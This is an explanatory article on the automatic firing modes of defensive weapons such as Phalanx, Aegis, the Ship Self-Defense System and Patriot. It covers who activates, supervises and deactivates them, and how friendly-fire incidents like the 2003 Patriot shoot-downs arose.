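# Automatic modes of defensive weapons: who switches them on, supervises them and switches them off

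## What an automatic mode is and why defences have one

An automatic mode is a setting in which a weapon system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a human stops it. Armed forces use such modes mostly in defensive weapons, which protect a ship, base or vehicle against something already flying towards it. Two well-known examples are Phalanx, a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. When the automatic mode is on, people no longer approve each shot. They still control the weapon, mainly by choosing the mode, and then by watching the system and stopping it when necessary.

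On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile (about 1.85 km) of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday* that a senior defence official confirmed the shot but would not explain why the ship had relied on the gun, when destroyers carry weapons that reach much farther. The same chain of work had to be complete before the missile arrived, whatever mode the gun was in.

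### The engagement sequence

The chain starts with detection, when a sensor, here a radar, picks up a return from something in the air. A single return is a poor basis for firing. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual of US air defence doctrine, a human operator or a machine process must evaluate the detections before they become a track, which is a digital representation of one object. The system then tracks the object as it moves.

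Classification settles what kind of object it is: an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, a drone. Identification settles whose it is. Military texts blur the two, because they also use "classification" for the result of identifying something, but the steps can fail separately. A radar can correctly class a jet as a jet while the crew takes an ally for an enemy. (The military term for firing on one's own or allied forces by mistake is fratricide.)

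The next steps are the decision to fire, the firing, and an assessment of whether the target is destroyed, which determines whether to fire again. Here, an engagement means the use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire to the result.

Phalanx can do nearly all of this alone. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file on the gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions the gun performs itself. An older Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, adds "cease fire" to the automatic functions and notes that separate systems usually do these jobs. Both lists include evaluating the threat, but neither includes identification. That may be a matter of wording, but identification is the step for which machines have the least information, since a radar return doesn't show which side an object belongs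 to.

### What the human does in each mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and recommends targets but fires only when a human authorises it. The table compares both modes, in simplified form, with a purely manual weapon, which serves more as a baseline than as a description of any modern system.

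| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator reads the sensor | System | System |
| Track | Operator | System | System |
| Classify | Operator | System | System |
| Identify | Operator | System proposes, operator checks against outside information | System applies its criteria, operator can intervene |
| Decide | Operator | Operator must authorise, or nothing happens | System proceeds unless the operator stops it |
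| Fire | Operator | System, once authorised | System |
| Assess | Operator | System and operator | System, with the operator watching |

The last two columns share most of their machinery and differ mainly in the row for the decision. An operator who does nothing prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. Hawley considers this a break in the history of air defence. Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it, but its automatic mode was a jump to something crews had not handled before.

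People who write about autonomous weapons, including the Congressional Research Service in its *Defense Primer* (2026), say that a human is "in the loop" if they must select or approve the targets, and "on the loop" if they monitor the weapon and can halt it.

### Two decisions

A person activates a system by putting it in a state where it can fire without a further human decision, and deactivates it by ending that state, either by changing the mode or by blocking the launchers or gun. In automatic mode, human judgement goes into the decision to activate the system rather than the decision to fire at a particular target.

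The operator in semi-automatic mode has one track on the screen and can use information that the radar does not provide, such as a radio call or a warning that a friendly aircraft is returning damaged. The person who activates an automatic mode decides about targets that have not appeared yet. That person has to judge what is likely to fly through the airspace over the next minutes or hours, and whether the system's criteria will separate hostile targets from everything else. If an airliner strays off its route an hour later, that judgement may no longer be right, even though nobody has made a new one.

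Safeguard, an early missile defence that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was designed to intercept a nuclear attack at the edge of space. In Hawley's account, once the crew was authorised to begin, the computer fought most of the battle. Practically all the human judgement went into that authorisation. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because almost nothing friendly flies at the edge of space and the tolerance for error in a nuclear war is very high. Patriot operates lower down, in air it shares with friendly and civil aircraft, so the same decision is far more demanding.

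The shift is incomplete, because someone can still interrupt an automatic engagement, and a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. Engineers also made some of the judgements years before activation, when they wrote the criteria. But the operator's remaining role may be small. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a person can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

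### Why anyone would accept this

One reason for an automatic mode is short warning. A missile that skims in at close range may leave a crew only seconds to respond, and it takes time for people to report a threat, discuss it and give an order. Kunstmann (2025), writing in *Close-in Weapons Systems* for the navy centre that tests these weapons, explains that they are automated because they have to respond faster than a human can react.

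The other reason is the saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive at once. Operators might have time to decide about a single missile but not about twenty together, because the same few people must identify each one and approve firing at it. Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical of automatic operation, accepts this reason for it, because operators who insist on approving every shot against a large salvo of ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed. He considers too little trust in the machine an error, as well as too much.

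US policy gives both reasons in one phrase. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current directive on defences against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", and the Department of Defense used the same words in the 2012 version. The policy uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that selects and engages targets itself while an operator can intervene.

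Both reasons apply much more strongly to missiles than to aircraft. A ballistic missile is fast and follows a distinctive path, and an object on that path is unlikely to be an airliner. An aircraft is slower and far easier to misidentify as friend or enemy. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode did not suit Patriot against ordinary air threats, and when the army first fielded the system in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow, however, that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks may have to accept less certain identification and a higher risk of friendly fire so that no missile gets through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what else is in the sky, so the commander has to judge it and cannot leave it to a setting on the weapon.

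### Authority, rules and identification

In a modern air defence, having the equipment ready does not by itself give anyone permission to fire. Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when and against what it may use weapons. They can be specific. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a rule against firing air-to-air weapons at targets beyond visual range or across a border. Engagement authority is the right of a named level of command to order or permit firing. In US doctrine it starts with the commander of the joint force, who can delegate it. For defence against ballistic missiles, the doctrine advises delegating it to the lowest practical level because there is so little time.

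Both depend on knowing what the target is. In identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft answers a radio query with a coded reply to show that it is friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out, many small friendly drones carry no IFF at all. So crews combine IFF with physical evidence, such as visual recognition or the point of origin, and with procedural evidence, which means that an aircraft counts as friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times.

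Some systems, including Patriot and the Aegis system on American warships, can also assign identities automatically. Automatic identification is separate from automatic firing. It saves work when the sky is crowded, but the same doctrine warns that it can lead to mistaken identification, friendly fire and attacks on civilians. An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a shot at a target that a machine has already labelled hostile.

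A weapons control status is a standing order to air defence units that tells them how sure they must be before they fire. US forces have three, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff word them as follows:

- **Weapons free**, the least restrictive, lets units engage "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE" (rules of engagement).
- **Weapons tight** is the one that normally applies: "Units may only fire on targets identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE."
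- **Weapons hold**, the most restrictive: "Units may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority."

If an unknown aircraft has not answered the IFF query and has done nothing hostile, a unit under weapons free may shoot at it because no one has shown that it is friendly, while a unit under weapons tight may not because no one has shown that it is hostile. Under either status, a unit that a missile directly threatens may normally engage the missile in self-defence, whoever launched it. Commanders can set different statuses at the same time for different areas and weapons, or one for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles.

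A status, which is an order to people, is easily confused with a mode, which is a setting on a machine. US forces generally pass the status by voice and chat, not over the data links that connect their weapon systems, so a crew has to receive the order and make sure the equipment is set to comply with it. A unit under weapons tight with its system in automatic mode is relying on the system's criteria for "hostile" to match those in the rules of engagement.

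### The weapons that have such modes

The oldest family still in wide use is close-in defences on ships, which fire guns, missiles or both at whatever has got past the longer-range weapons. SeaRAM, for instance, combines the sensors of Phalanx with a missile launcher, which gives it a longer range than the Phalanx gun. Ground-based air defence systems such as Patriot protect bases, cities and troops against aircraft and missiles. Other defences protect camps on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and Kunstmann lists a land-based version of Phalanx among them. Vehicle protection systems stop an incoming rocket or missile just before it hits a tank or other armoured vehicle.

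Counter-drone weapons are the newest family, and they overlap with the others. The current Phalanx, for example, can also engage drones. Identifying targets is difficult for these weapons because small drones are hard for traditional air defence sensors to detect, and the two sides' drones often look the same. A weapon in any of these families may not have an automatic mode, and one that does may not be using it on a given day.

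Much of the automation in these weapons is conventional rule-based software that predates modern machine learning. Engineers write criteria, and the program compares each track with them. The U.S. Navy dates the first production of Phalanx to 1978. One of the Patriot contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, so the core design dates from about 1970. The army has upgraded Patriot several times since. Hawley calls such algorithms "brittle" because they treat situations as black or white and handle unusual or ambiguous ones unreliably.

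Makers of newer products advertise artificial intelligence. Taylor (2026), in *Counter-UAS system for autonomous surface vessels unveiled by Leonardo DRS at Sea-Air-Space*, reported on a counter-drone package that, according to its maker, uses AI to combine radar and camera data. The company's description covers how the product observes the sky but not who or what decides to fire. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the official US definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so a gun from the 1970s can fall into the same category as a weapon built this year.

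## The settings on the console: how automatic modes are built

The settings available to crews can differ widely even between two weapons in the same policy category. On one, the operator picks between two modes, while on another, officers spend months before a voyage writing rules about which kinds of target the computer may fire at on its own. American forces have published enough about four systems, three on ships and one on land, to show what the crew sets and what the software then does.

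A mode's name is a poor guide to how automatic it is. The Phalanx mode that the Navy calls "manual" is semi-automatic, and one Aegis setting has "Auto" in its name although a human still has to act before the system fires.

### Phalanx

A crew can run Phalanx from a local control panel or from a remote one in the combat information center, the room from which sailors follow and fight a battle. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated Navy training text, describes two primary modes. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies threats, engages them and determines whether the gun has destroyed them. In manual mode, the program still searches for targets and evaluates them, but when it identifies a threat, it gives a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires the gun.

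In manual mode, therefore, the program picks a target from the raw radar picture, and the operator accepts or ignores its recommendation. A human makes a decision before the gun fires, but that decision may be a weak check on the program, because an operator needs information from elsewhere on the ship, and time to get it, to disagree.

The operator's main setting is the mode. The training text mentions one other control, an override for breaking off an engagement. It describes nothing like a menu where the crew could set the gun to treat one kind of target differently from another.

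The limits on automatic engagement matter more as the list of targets grows. Engineers designed Phalanx to shoot down anti-ship cruise missiles. A later version added an infrared sensor that lets crews also use the gun against small boats and low, slow or hovering aircraft such as helicopters. A helicopter near a warship is far more likely to be friendly than a missile skimming towards it. The training text ties automatic engagement to anti-ship missiles and to fast, low aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. It is unclear from the text whether the automatic mode also covers boats and helicopters.

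The gun's manufacturer, General Dynamics, gives a longer list of targets in its sales brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), including surface mines and "small terrorist aircraft". The company also claims that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out every step from search to kill assessment completely autonomously. These are a seller's claims about what the weapon can do, and they don't show which targets a navy leaves to the automatic mode.

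### The Ship Self-Defense System

Phalanx can work alone, with its own search and tracking radars. In 1991 the Navy began a demonstration programme to make such weapons work together. It aimed to connect existing and planned sensors and weapons through one control element, to give a ship a fast, automated response to several targets at once (Prengaman 2001). This work led to the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which consists of software and operator stations for ships without Aegis, including aircraft carriers and amphibious ships.

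Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, gives the goal as "leak-proof, affordable defense" of the ship against cruise missiles. A leak-proof defense lets no missile through, so every pause for approval looks like a weakness in the design, and the designers have a strong reason to offer an automatic mode.

The software first combines detections from the ship's radars, its receivers for enemy radio emissions and its IFF equipment. When several sensors detect the same missile, the software merges their reports into one composite track. It then identifies the threats, ranks them by priority and assigns weapons to them.

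The system's next step depends on its setting. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, which also covers SSDS, describes settings that range from a decision aid, which shows operators a "recommend engage" display, to an automatic weapon system, which fires by itself. In automatic mode the system can also jam the incoming missile's radar or release decoys such as chaff (strips that produce false radar echoes), alone or together with gunfire and missiles.

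A mistake does much more harm with some of those responses than with others. Releasing chaff against a friendly aircraft only wastes chaff, but firing a missile at it may kill the pilot. An officer could sensibly want the decoys set to automatic and the missiles set to "recommend".

The crew shapes the automation by entering doctrine statements, which are rules that the computer applies. *Ship Self Defense System*, a reference page on GlobalSecurity.org, distinguishes identification statements, which govern how the system classifies a track, from engagement statements, which govern how it responds to the track. An engagement statement can therefore work as intended and still send a missile at the wrong object, because an identification statement has mislabelled it.

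SSDS also makes it harder to tell what mode the Phalanx gun is in. It coordinates Phalanx with other weapons, so a ship can have two layers of automation, the gun's own and that of SSDS. An officer who wants to know whether the gun may fire without approval has to know how both are set.

The word "automatic" may also mean different things on different ships. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists six variants of the current system, each for a particular class of ship with its own sensors and weapons. The software also changes from version to version. In its report for the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E noted that the Navy was developing a version with major changes to the engagement doctrine and to the algorithms that schedule the weapons. After such an update, the console may offer the same modes while the system picks a different weapon or fires it at a different moment. DOT&E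 lists both anti-ship cruise missiles and threat aircraft as targets, so the system is meant to counter more than the missiles that prompted the project.

### Aegis

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons against aircraft, missiles, ships and submarines. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), a public fact file, credits its radar with tracking more than 100 targets at once. The best open account of its automatic settings comes from Paul Scharre, a policy analyst and former soldier, who visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, interviewed the commander, Captain Pete Galluch, and watched a crew run simulated engagements. He describes four settings for the use of weapons:

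- Manual: a human must directly engage each track.
- Semi-Auto: the computer prepares part of the firing solution, which is the set of calculations for hitting the track, and a human decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but a human must still take a positive action before the weapon fires.
- Auto-Special: the system fires at threats that meet its parameters unless a human stops it.

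Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode. Semi-Auto and Auto SM are both semi-automatic, but they differ in how much the computer does before a person decides.

On Aegis, as on SSDS, the crew applies these settings through doctrine statements. A doctrine statement is closer to a small program than to doctrine in the usual sense of written guidance for people, such as the air defence manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It specifies which tracks it covers and which kind of control applies to them, and the ship's central computer, Command and Decision, carries it out.

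One statement might put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special. Both can be active at the same time, so a ship can be in automatic mode for cruise missiles but not for aircraft.

The work starts months before the ship sails. A board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, and then proposes statements for the captain's approval. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. The statements form a library from which the captain can activate single statements or whole packages. Galluch told Scharre that activation takes seconds if the crew has already built and tested the statements.

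The packages fall into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the crew has time to consider each possible threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for saturation attacks, and Galluch groups those statements so that one button activates them all. He points out that the watch is only ten or twelve people, who can miss something if they are controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles come in.

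Activating several statements with one button is convenient, but two of them could apply to the same track and call for different kinds of control. Galluch's crews therefore check beforehand how the statements interact and whether together they defend the ship as intended. When the ship reaches its area of operations, they run the doctrine again with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would have made the system fire.

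This is a better test than a simulation ashore because the aircraft and radar conditions are real. Its weakness, as Scharre acknowledges, is that the crew learns only how the rules work in peacetime. In a war, there will be other things in the air, some of them belonging to an enemy trying to confuse the system.

Normally, none of this is switched on. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing "for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as it was tested and ready. Without active doctrine, the crew engages targets manually. This is one officer's account of his own practice and his community's outlook, and a crew that expects a fight will set up the ship differently.

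Crews also use weapon postures, numbered states of readiness that describe how far the ship is from being able to fire. *Battle Group Operations*, a Navy training slide that the Federation of American Scientists put online, gives an example for the Fifth Fleet with air and surface warfare in posture 1 and undersea warfare in posture 2. According to the instructor's note on the slide, nobody can fire any weapon from posture 3, 2 or 1 until operators take further action to move the system into "a more tactical mode". A doctrine statement, by contrast, governs what the computer does with a track, and a crew can prepare one thoroughly while the weapons are still several steps from use.

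Scharre also uses the case of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis warship, to argue for pre-written criteria. In 1988 its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on its normal commercial route and was transmitting IFF replies, so Scharre argues that well-crafted doctrine should not have led the ship to fire at it.

He is probably right, since a computer would not have lost track of the route in the middle of a gun battle. But the captain gave the order to fire, and a person can still fire manually when a doctrine statement does not trigger automatic fire. More automation could have helped on the Vincennes only if it had shown the crew that the track did not match what they thought it was, and they had believed the display.

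### Patriot

Patriot has separate settings for identifying a target and for firing at it. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the identification mode can be automatic or manual, and the engagement mode can be automatic or semi-automatic.

The two settings together determine where a human exercises judgement. When identification is manual and engagement is automatic, the person who labels a track hostile may in effect be deciding to fire, even if the labelling feels like clerical work.

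A battery's crew sits in the engagement control station, a shelter on a truck. Two operators work at consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. The weapon control computer ranks the most threatening eligible targets in what the army calls the to-be-engaged queue, and both consoles display it.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator works through a queue of targets, mainly from the top, and presses a button to engage each one. In automatic mode, the system works through the queue itself. If it can't engage the first target at once, it may go on to the next. The operator can still engage targets by hand in this mode.

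Automatic mode removes the button press, the only step that required someone to attend to each target in turn. When the army wrote the manual, a battery had up to eight launchers of four missiles each, so its engagement switch controlled as many as 32 missiles.

The battalion's control station can direct up to six batteries. When the battalion orders an engagement in semi-automatic mode, the battery operator acknowledges an alert on the console and then presses the engage button, so two people handle the target. The battalion can engage automatically only if the battery is also in automatic mode and under centralised control. The battalion operator therefore depends on a switch in another vehicle. Under the manual's communications planning, two stations can be up to 40 kilometres apart without a relay.

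Crews first load the system with data, a process the army calls initialization. The battalion enters the settings all its batteries share, including the assets to defend, the weapons control areas and the criteria for identifying targets. Each battery adds details specific to its site, such as the position and direction of its radar. The software applies the army's firing doctrine to these values, so the people who enter the identification criteria influence later automatic engagements.

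Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none, despite its many settings, because crews have a good deal of influence before the battle but little during it. If an operator decides ten minutes into a raid that aircraft returning from one direction now deserve a second look, there may be no good way to give the machine that instruction without leaving automatic mode.

The automatic logic came from Safeguard, which explains some of this. According to Hawley, the army kept the logic because it was available and because a mostly automated air defence might be useful in some conceivable situations in a war with the Soviet Union. Safeguard's designers had little reason to let an operator adjust the logic while it was running, because almost nothing friendly flies where the system was meant to operate.

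The 1987 manual describes Patriot as a weapon against aircraft, but from 1988 the army upgraded it to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. Hawley thinks semi-automatic mode does not provide enough support for such engagements, which are too complex and too short for a human to take part in each step. Crews came to rely on the automatic mode, which the army had first told them not to use. According to Hawley, the success of 1991 made the army complacent, and it kept trusting the automatic mode in situations with many more friendly aircraft.

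By 2003 crews could at least set automatic mode separately for the two kinds of target, though this choice was coarse compared with an Aegis doctrine library. Hawley describes batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" during the invasion of Iraq, so his "mostly" deserves some weight.

Scharre argues that the automation on Aegis reflects the intentions of the ship's captain, whereas on Patriot it reflected those of the designers and testers who had written the rules years earlier. According to the army's manual, Patriot crews did enter the criteria for identification, which weakens this contrast a little. But they were setting values within rules that other people had fixed, while an Aegis crew can write a separate rule for each threat.

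### One switch or many

The clearest argument for a finer division is that the possible errors have very different consequences. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) wrote that failing to launch at an incoming missile could kill thousands of people, while launching at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. He suggested that this difference might be one reason crews kept using automatic mode even though they had cause to doubt the radar.

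If one switch covers every type of target, a crew that leaves the system in automatic mode because of missiles also leaves it in automatic mode for aircraft, which puts friendly pilots at risk. With a separate setting for each type of target, the crew can accept quick, uncertain decisions about missiles but insist on slower ones about aircraft.

Dividing the modes by target type works only if the software identifies the type correctly. One of the aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003 was hit even though the mode was restricted to missiles, after the radar had produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

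Designers can also divide targets by where they are or how they move. Patriot's weapons control areas divide them by place, while the Phalanx training text singles out aircraft that are fast and low. These criteria only require the machine to track an object's position and movement, which radar does much better than identifying the object. But a friendly jet in trouble can also come in fast and low, and so meet the same criterion as an attacker.

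More settings also give crews more to learn and more ways to make mistakes. An Aegis crew has to write the statements, test how they overlap and remember which are active. Galluch told Scharre that "understanding the complexity of Aegis has been a thirty-year process". Hawley doubted that the army would train Patriot crews to the same standard, and if he is right, giving them an Aegis-style library might produce badly written rules. A few well-chosen settings are probably better than an unlimited number for a force that rotates its operators quickly.

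Some defences do such a narrow job that they need only one switch. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, a U.S. Army interview, Scharre groups vehicle protection systems with the automatic defences of ships. Both have a mode that a person turns on, supervises and can turn off. A vehicle protection system has to recognise a projectile about to hit the vehicle, and few friendly objects behave like that.

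Drones are a harder case for automatic modes because a small one may belong to either side. The public description of a new counter-drone product can also be less informative than an army manual from 1987. For example, Leonardo DRS's description of its 2026 counter-drone package does not list the firing modes, though buyers presumably receive a list.

### Who can see the setting

A setting is useful to a commander only if the commander knows what it is. This is comparatively easy on an Aegis ship, because the people who activate the doctrine work in the same room as those who watch the tracks. In Scharre's demonstration, they also reported each step aloud.

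A Patriot battalion is spread over several shelters, and a switch inside one of them sets a battery's engagement mode. In the 1987 design, the battalion received an alert when a battery changed its search sector, turned its radar on or off, or began to point the radar in a new direction. The battery's operational mode appeared instead on a status page, along with its number of ready missiles, so operators saw it only if they thought to look there.

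The army provided a function called "retrieve and compare", which let the battalion pull the data from each battery and check that all of them were working from the correct set. The battalion could use it to find a battery with an outdated list of defended assets. The function could not show the battalion officer what a battery was about to do with its launchers, which depended on both the mode and the state of the launchers.

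That combination surprised the battalion's tactical director in 2003. According to Hawley, he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so he did not foresee what an order to make the launchers ready would lead to. The information was available, but not where the decision was made. Bertuccelli's slides of an older console show a status panel with the defence condition, the attack warning and the weapons control status. All three are orders or warnings for people, and a crew could read them correctly without learning what its machine was about to do.

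The table lists the modes that the Navy, the army, manufacturers and researchers have described. "Not stated" in the third column means that the named source gives no default.

| System | Modes | Default setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automatic; "manual", in which the operator fires after a "recommend fire" indication | Not stated | *Close-In Weapon System Radar* |
| Ship Self-Defense System | Decision aid with a "recommend engage" display; automatic | Not stated | *Close-In Weapon System Radar* |
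| Aegis | Manual; Semi-Auto; Auto SM; Auto-Special, by type of threat | No doctrine active unless the crew expects a fight, according to Galluch | *Army of None* |
| Patriot, engagement | Semi-automatic; automatic | Operators follow unit procedures (1987); the first guidance was not to use automatic mode (1984) | U.S. Army; Hawley |
| Patriot, identification | Manual; automatic | Not stated | U.S. Army |
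| Vehicle protection systems | A supervised automatic mode that a person turns on and off | Not stated | U.S. Army, interview with Scharre |
| Leonardo DRS counter-drone package | None listed in the maker's description | Not stated | Leonardo DRS, as Taylor reported |

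## Who may switch the automatic mode on, and when

The person who turns an automatic mode on is often fairly junior, such as a petty officer at a Phalanx panel or a lieutenant in a Patriot shelter. By then, other people have made most of the decisions. Senior commands write the rules of engagement and set the weapons control status, and the people closer to the weapon choose the mode and launch. Permission to fire and readiness to fire do not always coincide. The crew of USS Stark had all the permission they needed in 1987, but nobody had made the ship's gun ready. Patriot batteries in Iraq lost permission in 2003 even though they were ready to fire.

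### At sea

A warship in a group gets much of its direction on air defence from outside the ship. Navies divide command of a group by type of threat, and one officer, the air defence commander, handles air threats for the whole force. This officer works under the group's overall commander, and the rules of engagement come from above the group commander. American ships in the Persian Gulf in 1987 received theirs from the Commander Middle East Force. The air defence commander applies the rules to the current situation, mainly by setting the control status and deciding which ship deals with which track.

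A ship's commanding officer holds authority over its weapons and answers for their use. Because captains have to sleep, they delegate part of this authority to a tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center. The official investigation into the attack on Stark, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form, describes a formal delegation. The captain had designated in writing both his tactical action officer and a weapons control officer, who directs the weapons from a separate console. The executive officer, who is second in command, had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency and to relieve him if necessary. Below them were the console operators, including the petty officer who operated Phalanx and was also responsible for a fire control radar, which tracks targets for the ship's other weapons.

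Who may switch on the automatic mode depends on the weapon. On an Aegis ship, the captain approves the doctrine statements before the voyage and controls which of them are active. Phalanx needs much less preparation, and a watch officer can order the switch to automatic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the attack on USS *Stark*, assumes this authority when it argues that the ship's tactical action officer should have put the gun on automatic.

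### Command by negation

A captain who had to approve every action would slow the ship's response. Navies therefore use command by negation, under which a subordinate acts within agreed limits unless a superior objects. Australians call it command by veto.

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, traces the practice to the Second World War. Radar brought in more information than a captain could use on the bridge, so the U.S. Navy created a separate room to combine it. Aircraft and guided weapons then made fighting so fast that no captain could stay well enough informed around the clock, so captains began to let officers in that room decide about weapons.

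In practice, an officer might announce that he intends to engage a track. If the captain, who is listening, says nothing, the officer goes ahead. The captain remains accountable either way. The arrangement works only if the two read the situation in much the same way, which takes training together.

A captain may give the officer more freedom when the enemy is close or the weapons are at a higher state of readiness, and may set different limits for when the captain is out of the room. The officer may take some actions without permission but must report them immediately afterwards. According to the same article, captains never delegate the launch of strike weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. There is usually time to consult the captain before attacking a target ashore, but often not before defending against a missile.

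Time also limits what a headquarters ashore can do. In ballistic missile defence, it may have a better picture than the ship and can tell the ship where to look, but communications are too slow for it to run the engagement, and the commander at sea keeps the veto.

Under both command by negation and automatic mode, an action goes ahead unless someone objects. A ship can use both at once, as the Australian article describes for the Aegis-equipped Hobart-class destroyers. It can then launch a missile if the captain doesn't object to the officer's choice of settings and the operator doesn't object to the machine's choice of target.

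A captain who stays silent and lets an officer act knows more about what he is allowing than an operator who lets the machine act. The officer says aloud what he is about to do and can explain why, while the operator has to work out from a display what the machine is about to do. It would therefore make sense for a captain to require officers always to announce that they are about to switch the automatic mode on, since that may be the last intention he hears.

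### On land

The chain of command for land-based weapons starts with the joint force commander, who commands all the services in a theatre, and an area air defence commander, usually a senior air force officer. One reason for putting an air force officer in charge of army missiles is that the missiles fly in the same airspace as that officer's aircraft. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01*, places the army's fires under the joint force commander's directives and whatever authority higher commanders have delegated.

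The need for coordination is clearest at long range. The U.S. Army advises Patriot commanders to consider engaging formations of enemy aircraft far out, before or after friendly fighters attack them, but warns that this takes extensive coordination through the theatre's identification and engagement authority. A battery that fired without coordinating could easily hit a friendly fighter.

At the battalion level, the commander and staff plan the defence, but the officer on shift in the control station, the tactical director, directs the batteries' engagements. In each battery's shelter, a tactical control officer supervises the engagement and the operators at the consoles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) lists tactical directors and tactical control officers among its intended readers separately from battalion and battery commanders. A unit's commander may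 therefore be asleep or elsewhere when the officer on shift has to act on the unit's standing procedures.

The chain also depends on radios. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. A battery in that position has to rely on permission it received earlier.

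The table simplifies both chains. Higher commanders can keep any of these decisions for themselves.

| Decision | At sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Commanders above the ship | Joint force commander and above |
| Weapons control status | Force air defence commander | Area air defence commander, or a level to which that commander delegates |
| Mode | Captain in advance; tactical action officer on watch | Commanders, through unit procedures; officers on shift in the battalion and battery |
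| Launch | Tactical action officer or another delegate, through a console operator | Tactical director or tactical control officer, through a console operator |

Whoever chooses automatic mode in effect also makes the launch decision, perhaps without the rank a launch would normally require.

### Self-defence and the loss of Patriot's authority

All these controls normally leave the right of self-defence in place. According to the U.S. Air Force, that right is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. It might not cover defending others, which separate instructions usually settle. On a ship, an officer acting under the captain's delegated authority is always allowed, and expected, to use force in self-defence and tell the captain afterwards.

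This matters less for Patriot than for Phalanx, which mostly defends its own ship. Patriot crews mostly defend other people, and they need engagement authority from higher command to do so.

When a machine makes the judgement that triggers a standing permission to fire, its error can make it permissible to fire on a friendly aircraft. In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. One battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the jet as such a missile. Hawley points out that the engagement was permissible as self-defence.

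In the second shoot-down, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A Patriot battery fired at it, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F-18 that happened to be there. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically authorised the engagement.

Hawley objects that warning of a ballistic missile often comes too late for anyone to ask permission and get an answer. In his view, the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot fired no more missiles during the campaign, and "luckily", as he puts it, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

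He is right about the timing, but the Air Force's decision was also understandable. Its pilots were flying over batteries that had just destroyed two friendly aircraft, and nobody yet knew exactly why. As a temporary measure, the order protected aircraft that were overhead all day by weakening the defense against a threat that had become rare. It is much harder to defend as a permanent rule, because in a war with frequent missile attacks a unit that must wait for a call may not get to fire at all.

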